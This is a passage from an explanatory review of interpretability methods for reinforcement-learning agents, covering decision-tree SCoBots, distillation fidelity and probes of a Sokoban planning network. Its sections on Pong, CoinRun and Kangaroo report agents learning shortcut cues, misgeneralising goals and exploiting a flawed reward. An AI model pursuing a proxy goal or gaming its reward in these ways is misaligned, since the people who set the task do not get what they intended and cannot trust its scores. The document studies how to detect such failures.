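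None of these tests can compare an explanation with a known correct answer, because nobody fully knows how the trained network works. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes testing explanation methods on the games console itself, where every step of the computation is known. Researchers can then check whether a method identifies the parts of the input that actually produced the output. A method that fails on the console would be hard to trust on an agent, but one that passes could still fail on a trained network, which lacks the console's orderly design.

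## What has reading a policy revealed that scores and heat maps missed?

In the best-known example, Pong agents that easily beat their opponent turned out to be following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Their scores gave no sign of this and their heat maps looked sensible, but a decision tree with readable inputs revealed it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the shortcut using their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), described in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

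### From objects to relations to actions

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer that passes only named, human-chosen quantities to the next step. Researchers have mostly used it to classify images. One model turns a picture into concepts, such as an object's colour, and a second model predicts the class from those concepts alone. If the answer is wrong, a person can check whether the first model got the concepts wrong or the second model misused them.

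Games also depend on how objects relate to each other, so SCoBots have two bottlenecks in a row:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

The object extractor $\omega$ turns the latest frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$, with each object's class, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous position. The relation extractor $\mu$ then applies functions that people wrote in advance, such as the distance between two objects along one axis or the speed of an object, to produce $\Gamma_t$, which can also include plain object properties. The action selector $\rho$, a decision tree, uses $\Gamma_t$ to pick the action $a_t$. In Pong, for example, $\omega$ lists the ball and the two paddles, $\mu$ calculates that the ball is 22 pixels below the player's paddle, and the tree can move the paddle down.

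Delfosse and colleagues first use PPO to train a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, to choose actions from the relations. They then use VIPER to distill this network into a tree, so the tree learns from the network rather than directly from the reward. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while the networks did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can compute distances from positions internally.

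They trained agents on nine Atari games for 20 million frames, with three random seeds, and compared them with deep agents, which used PPO and a standard convolutional network on the last four frames. They also trained *guided* SCoBots, for which a person removed concepts that seemed unnecessary and, in some games, added a reward based on the remaining ones. The table gives average scores for five of the games.

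| Game | Deep agent | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

Guidance doesn't always help. In Boxing, the guided agents scored well below the unguided ones, perhaps because the person removed something useful.

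### The shortcut in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues followed the path through an unguided SCoBot's decision tree at one moment of a game to see why the agent had moved its paddle. The decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

This seemingly strange way of playing makes sense because the game has the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. When a random agent played for 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, recorded every ten frames, had a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always lined up with the ball too.

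Suppose both paddles are at height 100 and the ball is at 102 (invented numbers). An agent that tracks the ball and one that tracks the opponent will both stay put. If the ball then drifts to 140 and the opponent follows it, both agents will move to about 140. But if the opponent stays at 100, the agent that tracks it will stay there too, and the ball will easily pass its paddle, which is only 16 pixels tall.

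Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents rely on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This explains the deep agents' behavior better than that of the SCoBots, which get object positions from the console's memory rather than the screen.

Heat maps of the deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. The opponent's paddle would light up whether the agent watches the ball and aims past the opponent, as most people would assume, or uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is.

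They then tested the agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent still plays but is invisible. Both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots fell to about the level of random play. The readable design had therefore not stopped SCoBots from learning the same shortcut as the deep agents, but it let a person see the shortcut and know what to remove.

Removing the opponent from the list of objects fixed the problem and barely changed the score in ordinary Pong, from 17.2 to 17.5. The guided agents could also play against the invisible opponent, though the paper shows those scores only in a chart, without exact figures. They win by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach, which doesn't require seeing the opponent. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent.

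The test with the invisible opponent is not conclusive on its own, because hiding an object gives the agent an input it has never seen, and it might fail for that reason alone. In a second variant, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. This is more convincing because the agent still sees all three objects. The strongest evidence is probably Kohler and colleagues' edited INTERPRETER program, which did not fail against this lazy opponent. They had changed only one test in the program, so the opponent's height must have caused the original program's failure.

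It is also unclear whether the SCoBot that failed was the tree that people had read. The results chart's caption seems to describe the unguided agents as networks that had not yet been distilled into trees. If so, reading the tree correctly revealed a weakness in the network it came from.

### The general problem

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader kind of failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters placed it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

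The reward for the coin was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. Goal misgeneralisation needs an unintended goal like this, which correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. The training levels must also be varied enough for the agent to learn real skills. Otherwise it may memorise a sequence of moves and get stuck when anything changes, which is a failure of capability.

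The two failures can produce the same score, so Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell them apart. They compare the probability of the agent's path $\tau$ if it were pursuing some goal, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, with the path's probability under an arbitrary policy, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If the reward is low and the first probability is higher, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for a policy that went to the goal's old location and about 7% for a policy that had memorised its moves. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger tasks.

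They consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual remedies can backfire. If an agent plans with a learned model of the world and a biased model of the reward, improving the world model may only help it reach the wrong goal.

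The Pong shortcut only partly fits this definition. An agent that lines up with a motionless opponent is competently pursuing the wrong target, but flailing when the opponent is invisible looks more like a failure of capability. Another possible reading is that the agent has the right goal, returning the ball, but uses an unreliable cue to locate it. For an engineer who wants to fix the agent, identifying that cue matters more than naming the failure.

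CoinRun provides another example of a misleading heat map. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 cases, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall. A reader could have concluded otherwise from their heat map of the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, which highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin. The map showed what the critic valued, but the policy chooses the agent's actions, so predicting them requires looking at the policy.

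### Kangaroo and Skiing

In two other games, Delfosse and colleagues found problems caused by the reward. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total, so agents tend to stay there and punch. The agents are doing exactly what the reward encourages, so this is not goal misgeneralisation.

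The guided SCoBots received an extra reward for moving up and for walking left or right, depending on the floor. They completed the level in every test, while the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots did not, even though the unguided SCoBots scored close to a human on average. The extra reward almost specifies the route, so the improvement isn't surprising.

In Skiing, the game penalises the agent for time at every step but rewards it for passing between pairs of flags only at the end, which makes it hard to learn what the flags are for. The first extra reward, for being close to the flags, produced an agent that stopped between them and stayed there. After a reward for speed was added, the guided agents scored −6,530, about 83% of the way from random play to a human's score. The paper says they reached human scores, but its own figures fall a little short.

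The tree for Skiing was reassuring to read. In one state, the agent steered right because the horizontal distance to the left-hand flag was greater than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason.

Neither of these repairs depended much on the tree. Anyone watching the agent play can see that it punches monkeys or stops between flags. The object list made the new rewards easy to write, but a deep agent could learn from the same rewards. Pong is different because the agent's behaviour there looked right.

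### An agent that never looked for the goal

Using SYMPOL, their method for training a hard decision tree directly, Marton and colleagues found a case more like CoinRun. In the grid world DistShift, an agent has to get past lava to reach a goal. The goal is always in the top right corner, and the lava never moves during training. The SYMPOL agent solved the task consistently. Its average score was 0.939, compared with 0.951 for a neural network.

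The agent sees a 3 × 3 grid, and each test in the tree checks whether a certain object is on one of its squares. According to Marton and colleagues, the policy amounts to keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which makes it follow the wall, and not stepping into lava. The policy has no rule for finding the goal, and the agent reaches it because the wall happens to lead there.

Researchers predicted from the agent's decision tree that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it did get stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. Neural networks failed in the same way. When the researchers retrained the tree on random layouts, the new tree avoided walls and lava and tested for the goal, and the agent solved the random layouts.

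*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* presents the case again and argues that finding this problem without a readable policy would take external methods or complex test cases. That seems too strong, because the test that confirmed the problem only moved the goal and the lava. The designers of DistShift built it to check for misgeneralisation, so anyone using it would have a good idea of what to try. The tree's advantage was that a person could see the problem before running any test.

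### Testing agents on easier games

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 altered versions of 16 Atari games, and the collection has since grown to more than 224 versions of 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so the software changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. To make Pong's opponent lazy, for instance, it keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value while the ball is moving towards the player.

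Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used these versions to look for shortcuts in a range of agents. They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder, so that a lower score would be unlikely to reflect added difficulty. The table shows average scores before and after four of the changes, for agents trained only on the original games.

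| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing | Player is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Frostbite | Ice blocks are lined up and do not move | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

About 130 people also each played one game and then an altered version of it. On average, they did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games, including all four in the table. Some of this improvement may come from practice on the original. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents could not. But practice can hardly explain the whole gap between people and agents, since an agent that beats its opponent by 99 points and then loses after a change of colour has clearly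 not learned to box in general.

In Kangaroo, the faulty reward again explains the agents' scores. An agent that has learned to earn its points by punching monkeys will score nothing once the monkeys are gone. A collapse in score on an easier version of the game therefore doesn't prove that the agent relied on a misleading cue.

SCoBots were competitive with deep agents that had trained only briefly. Those agents averaged 790 in Kangaroo after 20 million frames, while the PPO agents in this study averaged 13,525 in the ordinary game after 200 million.

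Readable agents also did worse after the changes. SCoBots lost about 20% of their performance overall, the smallest drop of any agent, and less than 30% in nine of the 15 games where people also played. Changes of colour had little effect on agents that received objects instead of pixels, but most changes to how the game works still hurt them badly. Blüml and colleagues conclude that using objects helps but isn't enough.

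### What reading added to testing

Altering a game can expose an agent's shortcut whether or not its policy is readable. Someone who thought of hiding Pong's opponent could have found the deep agents' weakness without building a SCoBot. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on CoinRun. They knew the coin had always been in one place, so they only had to move it.

It is hard to know what to change in a test. Pong is one of the simplest and most studied games in the field, yet Delfosse and colleagues say nobody had known about this shortcut. The tree showed which object to interfere with. Reading a policy can also explain a failure that a test has found. The Boxing scores show that changing the player's colour ruins the agents' play, but not whether the agents had used the colour to find the player, to tell the boxers apart or for something else. Once the cue is known, an engineer can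 remove it, as with the opponent in Pong, or vary it in training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

But a reader can only find shortcuts among the concepts that the tree receives. People chose the objects, their properties and the relations between them. If they had left out the opponent, SCoBots would have played Pong well and nobody would have discovered that the deep agents relied on the opponent. Likewise, reading an agent without colour inputs can't reveal that a network in Boxing depends on colour. People also have to judge which cues are legitimate. Watching the opponent works well in ordinary Pong, and it counts as a shortcut only because the designers wanted the agent to track the ball.

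Delfosse and colleagues also took the objects as given, using OCAtari's near-perfect extraction. To imitate a real detector, they hid 5% of the objects and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions. The small networks still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but a real detector's errors are unlikely to be so random. It might, for example, miss the ball whenever it is near a paddle, and the tree's explanation for an action would then look clear but rest on wrong information about the game.

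The evidence consists of a few successes that researchers chose to report, so it is hard to tell how much reading a policy helps in general. Researchers could measure this by training agents with known shortcuts and giving them to two groups of engineers. Both groups could alter the game, but only one could read the policy, and the researchers would compare how many shortcuts each group found.

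## Does a distilled copy explain the network it was copied from?

The tree that exposed the Pong shortcut was distilled from a network, so it could have misrepresented that network. Delfosse and colleagues had good grounds to trust the tree only after they changed the opponent and the agents failed.

A distilled copy can earn as high a return as the original network. It can also choose the same actions, which fidelity measures, or rely on the same features of the state and use them in the same way. Return matters most for deployment. Understanding the network requires a copy that uses the same features in the same way, which is much harder to check than return or fidelity.

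### Equal returns from different actions

The copy with the highest fidelity to an expert can earn far less return than a copy that almost never chooses the same actions. The corridor example from Bastani and colleagues shows this once we add numbers. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor, nine steps from either end, with a time limit of 30 steps. The expert walks left for eight steps and then turns down a side passage, which leads to a reward of 30. The right-hand end holds a reward of 29.5, and the left-hand end holds nothing. Only two copies are available, one that always goes left and one that always goes right.

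| Copy | Steps on which it disagrees with the expert | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 9 of 10 | 29.5 |

(Bastani and colleagues put the disagreement at 1 step in 30 and 29 in 30, but by their own account both walks end after ten steps. Their conclusion holds either way.)

An engineer should deploy the copy that goes right. But anyone who read that copy to learn what the expert does would conclude that the expert heads for the right-hand end, when it does the opposite. VIPER's weighting of states favours the same copy, so the weighting suits deployment better than explanation.

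A copy can earn a perfect score and still behave differently from its network. The toy Pong tree earned the full return in testing, as its network did, but it lost from a starting position that the network could handle.

In a more visible example, a student project titled *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) took a network that balances a pole on a cart and distilled it into a tree of depth 7. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, and the network also had a perfect record. But the network pushes the cart smoothly and holds the pole nearly still. The tree has one fixed push per leaf, so it keeps switching between pushes in opposite directions, and the pole rocks from side to side. This switching could cause severe wear on real hardware. The returns are equal because the task gives one point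 for each step the pole stays up, however roughly the agent balances it.

Al-Tamari and Kadour also compared the two controllers' outputs on the same recorded states. They report a strong correlation but no figure for it. The jerky control shows up when the tree drives the cart itself. (They put the rocking at about 0.5 radians to either side, which can't be right if an episode ends at 0.209, as they also write.)

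Some researchers use the word "fidelity" for a comparison of returns. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) builds a tree whose nodes are future actions rather than tests. A program simulates the network many times from the current state and groups the runs by the action the network takes next. This produces a branching plan that a person can inspect before approving the first step. In one task, the agent chooses the order in which five cities start a vaccination programme. Over 100 random starting states, the average return was −149.8 for the network and −152.2 for the trees, a drop of 1.6%. LIME, which fits a linear formula to a network's behaviour near one state, lost 23.0%.

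This test is lenient because, even when a tree controls the agent, the network still picks every action after the first, and the tree only limits it to the actions on the branches. In a second task, a grid world, the network also took over completely once the agent reached the end of a branch. Trees with a maximum depth of 3 lost 1.3% of the return, and trees with a maximum depth of 10 lost 4.4%. The shallow trees probably did better because they returned control to the network sooner, so this measure gives a better score to a tree that shows less of the agent's plans.

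### Fidelity, and the states behind the figure

Several recent papers report return and fidelity separately. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the copy and the network choose the same action, and *ReShap* (2026) reports that percentage alongside the return. For continuous actions, *ORCAID* (2026) measures the squared error between the copy's output and the network's. It also suggests that slight differences in action can unbalance the stick in one balancing task. A copy can therefore match a network closely and still earn a much lower return.

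SILVER reports a study in which 30 people with some training in reinforcement learning saw scenes from Ms. Pac-Man and had to work out which action its tree would choose. The researchers selected this tree partly because it had outperformed the network it came from. The study can show whether people can read the tree, but not whether the tree describes the network, and the tree's higher score suggests that the two play differently.

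A fidelity figure also depends on which states it is measured on. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) distilled agents for 13 Atari games into decision trees. The agents saw pixels, while the trees received a list of the shapes on the screen with their positions and velocities. For each game, they trained the tree on 25 episodes in which the agent started after 0 to 24 idle moves, then tested it on five more with 25 to 29 idle moves. The tree chose the same action as the agent in 99.5% of the states in Space Invaders, 90.0% in Pong and 58.0% in Boxing.

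Episodes that differ only in a few idle moves at the start may be very similar. In a second experiment, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which made the episodes more varied. Fidelity fell in 11 of the 13 games. In Space Invaders it dropped from 99.5% to 65.3%, and in Asterix from 95.7% to 66.9%. The high fidelity in the first experiment seems to depend partly on how repetitive the episodes were.

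Both experiments used only states from games the agent played, so the figures don't cover states it rarely reaches or altered versions of the game. Those are often the situations where people most want to know what an agent will do.

### The same actions for different reasons

A tree with 97% fidelity on a large and varied set of states may still rely on different features from the network, because two features of a game can change together. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball. Two trees could be identical except that one compares the player's paddle with the ball and the other compares it with the opponent's paddle. If they choose the same action in 99% of the recorded states, their fidelity can differ by at most one percentage point, whichever cue the network uses. CART will pick the test that fits the sample slightly better, and which one that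 is may depend on chance.

An experimenter has to see what the network does in states where the two trees disagree, for example because the opponent has stopped following the ball. Recording more ordinary games won't help much.

This problem is starker in the vaccination task. Mern and colleagues learned from the tree that the network starts with cities where many people are still susceptible rather than those with the most infections. They explain that this gives the vaccine time to take effect. But at the start of an episode, everyone who isn't infected is susceptible, so each number determines the other. The network may be responding to a high number of susceptible people or a low number of infected ones, and fitting a tree to its first choices can't show which.

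This can matter a great deal outside games. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS may use only those two, in a non-linear way, and a linear copy could still give weight to race. Rudin doesn't claim to know how COMPAS works, but argues that a copy can't show whether it depends on race.

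Correlated features are especially troublesome for questions about why the agent didn't do something else, because answering them requires identifying what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) answers such "why not" questions using a decision tree in place of the agent's policy. If the Pong tree relies on the wrong cue, its answer will be wrong ("the opponent would have had to be lower"), even if it predicted every action in the recorded games.

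### Testing for shared reasons

Sieusahai and Guzdial were aware that their copies might be right for the wrong reasons, and they devised a test. It works as follows:

1. Take a state from one of the agent's games and find the shapes that contributed most to the copy's prediction.
2. Replace the features of those shapes with values from other moments in the game, in up to 800 different ways.
3. Keep the altered state that most reduces the copy's confidence in its original action.
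4. Show that state to the agent and see whether its action changes.

The first three steps don't involve the agent. If the agent relies on the same shapes as the copy, its action should often change in the fourth step. Its action changed in 72% of cases on average over the 13 games, which Sieusahai and Guzdial regard as strong alignment. The table shows the results for five of the games.

| Game | Fidelity on new episodes | Agent changed its action |
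|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| Pong | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Gopher | 98.1% | 46.8% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 40.6% |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 86.0% |

In Asterix, the copy nearly always chose the agent's action, but altering the shapes the copy relied on usually made no difference to the agent. In Boxing, the agent usually reacted to this kind of change, even though the copy was often wrong about its action. Over all 13 games, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.1. If the second column measures whether the copy and the agent share reasons, fidelity is a very poor predictor of shared reasons.

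But the second column may be a poor measure of this. Sieusahai and Guzdial don't report how often the agent changed its action when they altered shapes that the copy ignored. In Boxing, the network might change its action after almost any change to the screen, which would make the 86.0% meaningless. They also counted every change of action, whether or not the agent switched to the action that the copy predicted.

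This test used an ensemble of 100 trees instead of the single tree that a person would read. The researchers don't expect this to matter, since the single tree had matched the agent's actions about as well as the ensemble had. But that only shows that the two kinds of copy had similar fidelity, and the test was meant to go beyond fidelity.

### Agents whose reasons are known

Checking an explanation is easier if someone already knows the right answer. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote simple agents by hand for a simulated rescue mission. One agent explored every room before clearing any rubble. Another cleared rubble as soon as it found some, and a third followed a fixed route and ignored everything around it.

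Their method distills an agent into a decision tree using DAgger. For each decision, it gives the tests along the tree's path to a language model, which writes an explanation. They scored the explanations against the agents' known strategies, rather than the tree's actions against the agents' actions. The hardest cases were states in which exploring and clearing rubble would lead to the same move. In 20 such cases where the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy 90% of the time when given the tree's path. Without the path it never did, because it assumed the agent was there to clear rubble.

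The agent with the fixed route shows that a prediction can be correct for the wrong reasons. When GPT-4 received samples of the agent's past behaviour instead of the tree's path, it noticed that the agent kept going north and south and predicted the next move correctly in 65% of cases, but it recognised the strategy in only 5%. When it received the path, it recognised the strategy in 80% of cases but predicted the next move correctly in only 40%, because the path often contains little information about what comes next.

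These results are encouraging for tree-based explanations, but the agents followed rules that a tree can easily express. A trained network may not follow such rules.

People's opinions of an explanation are not a reliable check on its accuracy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues asked 29 participants to judge explanations, and the participants could not reliably spot false statements in them. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but said they had still liked it at least as much as one based on the distilled tree.

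### Replace the network, or explain it?

Rudin concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. She argues that a copy that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, and that any other copy must be wrong about the original somewhere. A copy that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about what the model does on one decision in ten, and users can't tell which ones. They also have two models to troubleshoot if something goes wrong.

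This advice would be hard to follow if interpretable models performed much worse. Rudin thinks they usually don't, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which helped them find errors in the data. A model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs.

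Some reinforcement-learning tasks fit this argument well. In cart-pole, a single comparison is enough, so it would make no sense to deploy the network and keep the tree as its explanation. The argument is harder to apply to walking robots, where distilled trees can perform far worse than their networks. Rudin's examples also come mostly from prediction with tabular data, which doesn't require extracting objects from a camera image first.

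Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" seems too strong. It holds for a copy that is simpler than the model and is supposed to reproduce all of its behaviour. But an explanation can be a limited claim, such as "this network loses track of the ball when the opponent stops moving". An experimenter can test such a claim, and it can be entirely true even though it doesn't predict most of the network's actions.

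The advice also assumes that people are free to choose another model. A researcher who wants to know what a network learned in training can't replace it, and neither can an investigator who has to find out why a network crashed a vehicle, because studying a new policy wouldn't explain the original network. They can still use copies, but Rudin's objections are a good reason to treat what a copy shows as a hypothesis and test it on the network.

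Zhang, Guo and colleagues accept that their explanations may not reflect how the agent really decides, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. After all, people get by with rough ideas of what their pets and other people are thinking. This is fair if the aim is to work alongside a robot and anticipate its next move, but it doesn't help the investigator, who needs to know what actually caused the crash.

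### Copying people

An experimenter can feed a network any state and observe the result. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain how clinicians diagnose Alzheimer's disease, where such experiments are impossible and the only data are records of test results and of what the clinicians did.

They can't simply fit a tree to the latest test result, because a clinician's decision may depend on everything that came before. Their method, INTERPOLE, therefore describes a clinician in two parts. The first is a rule for updating beliefs about the patient after each observation. The second links beliefs to actions. Each action $a$ has a typical belief $\mu_a$, and the closer the clinician's current belief $b$ is to it, the more likely the action becomes:

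$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{-\eta \lVert b-\mu_a\rVert^2}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\eta \lVert b-\mu_{a'}\rVert^2}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how consistently the clinician takes the action whose typical belief is closest to their own. Suppose a clinician thinks a patient has a 20% chance of being healthy, 70% of mild impairment and 10% of dementia. The typical belief for ordering a scan is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and for doing nothing it is (0.9, 0.1, 0). The squared distances are 0.02 and 0.86, so with $\eta = 5$ the model gives a scan a probability of about 98%. A reader can see roughly how worried the clinician has to be before ordering a scan.

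INTERPOLE doesn't assume that the clinician's beliefs are accurate or that the decisions are good. This makes sense for a tool meant to audit medical practice, since those assumptions could hide the mistakes it should reveal. But it also leaves more ways to explain the same records. Suppose a clinician orders a scan only after two poor memory tests. The clinician may have been slow to update their beliefs about the patient, or may have suspected a problem after the first test but wanted more certainty before acting on that belief.

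Hüyük and colleagues choose the explanation that is most probable given the records and some prior assumptions. This is reasonable, but the best explanation may be only slightly more probable than the next. Records of patients with other sequences of results might distinguish the two. If they didn't, someone would have to test the clinician on invented cases, much as an experimenter tests a network on an altered game.

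## Can an agent be understood if its network was not designed to be interpretable?

Researchers can study a network that wasn't designed to be interpretable by distilling a copy of it. They can also look inside the network for numbers that represent something, then change those numbers to see whether the agent acts differently. The most detailed work of this kind is on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. Playing well seems to require planning, though good rules of thumb might be enough.

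### A memory laid out like the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an architecture that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent is *model-free*, meaning it has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves. It learned from reward over 250 million steps and then solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

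The levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The network chooses a move as follows:

1. An encoder turns the board into a grid of the same size with 32 numbers for each square.
2. Three recurrent layers process this grid in turn. Each has a memory, the *cell state*, which also holds 32 numbers for each square. To update a square, a layer uses the 3 × 3 patch around it and a summary of the whole board.
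3. The three layers run three times before every move. Each run is a *tick*.
4. The last part of the network turns the final layer's output into probabilities for the possible moves.

Each of the 32 numbers, taken across all the squares, makes up a *channel*, which is in effect a small map of the board.

### Reading the route

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things for each square: the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, and the direction in which it will next step onto the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The rest of the game shows which was correct.

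A *linear probe* tests whether the answers are present in the cell state. It takes the 32 numbers $g$ at one square, computes a score for each answer $k$ and picks the answer with the highest score:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w_k$ on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probe has only 160 weights, so it can hardly compute a route by itself. For comparison, they trained other probes on the board instead of the cell state.

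Since "never" is correct for most squares, a probe that always gave this answer would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, averaged over the five answers. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each answer, and a perfect score is 100.

| Prediction | Probe's input | One square | 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | Cell state (middle layer) | 93.5 | 94.7 |
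| Box pushes | Board | 25.4 | 52.3 |
| Agent's steps | Cell state (middle layer) | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Agent's steps | Board | 22.6 | 46.2 |

Giving the probes a larger patch of the cell state barely improves their predictions, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square's position. The board is a weak baseline, because a linear formula that sees only nine squares cannot find a route around walls. Still, when the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often with a few mistakes.

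Other probes were trained to read the plan as a list of actions, such as "left in three steps' time". They took the whole cell state as input and had 10,240 weights, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the board. The network apparently stores its plan by place rather than by time. Someone who looked only for a list of actions might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

### Changing the route

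A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To test whether the agent acts on the plan, Bush and colleagues edited the cell state during play by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a single arrow's vector at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size instead.

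| Layer | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. Their results also varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it looks.

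Another experiment is harder to explain as mere disturbance. In 200 levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor, and the unedited agent makes this mistake every time. Adding an arrow that leads the agent into the corridor, or one that moves the box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. But in the middle layer, the arrow for the box worked no better than a random vector.

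Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on a standard set of hard levels. They also edited the network more precisely. Suppose a square has just two numbers, (3, 1), and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "up". The scores are 3 and 1. Adding the weights for "up" gives (3, 2), so "right" still wins. Taufeeque and colleagues instead raise the score of the desired answer to a chosen value $\alpha$ and set the other scores to zero. For a probe with weights $p$ and a network state $h$, the smallest change that raises the score enough is

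$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h).$$

With $\alpha = 30$, the example becomes (0, 30), and "up" wins easily.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits with the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

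The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but editing the network with it does almost nothing, so a high F1 score is poor evidence that the agent uses what a probe finds. The boxes' directions clearly do affect the agent's moves. The success rate for editing them rises to 82.5% under a generous count, which accepts an edit if any of the three alternative directions works without obviously trapping the box. When the editing stops, the agent usually finds a better plan and follows it.

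### What the agent does with extra time

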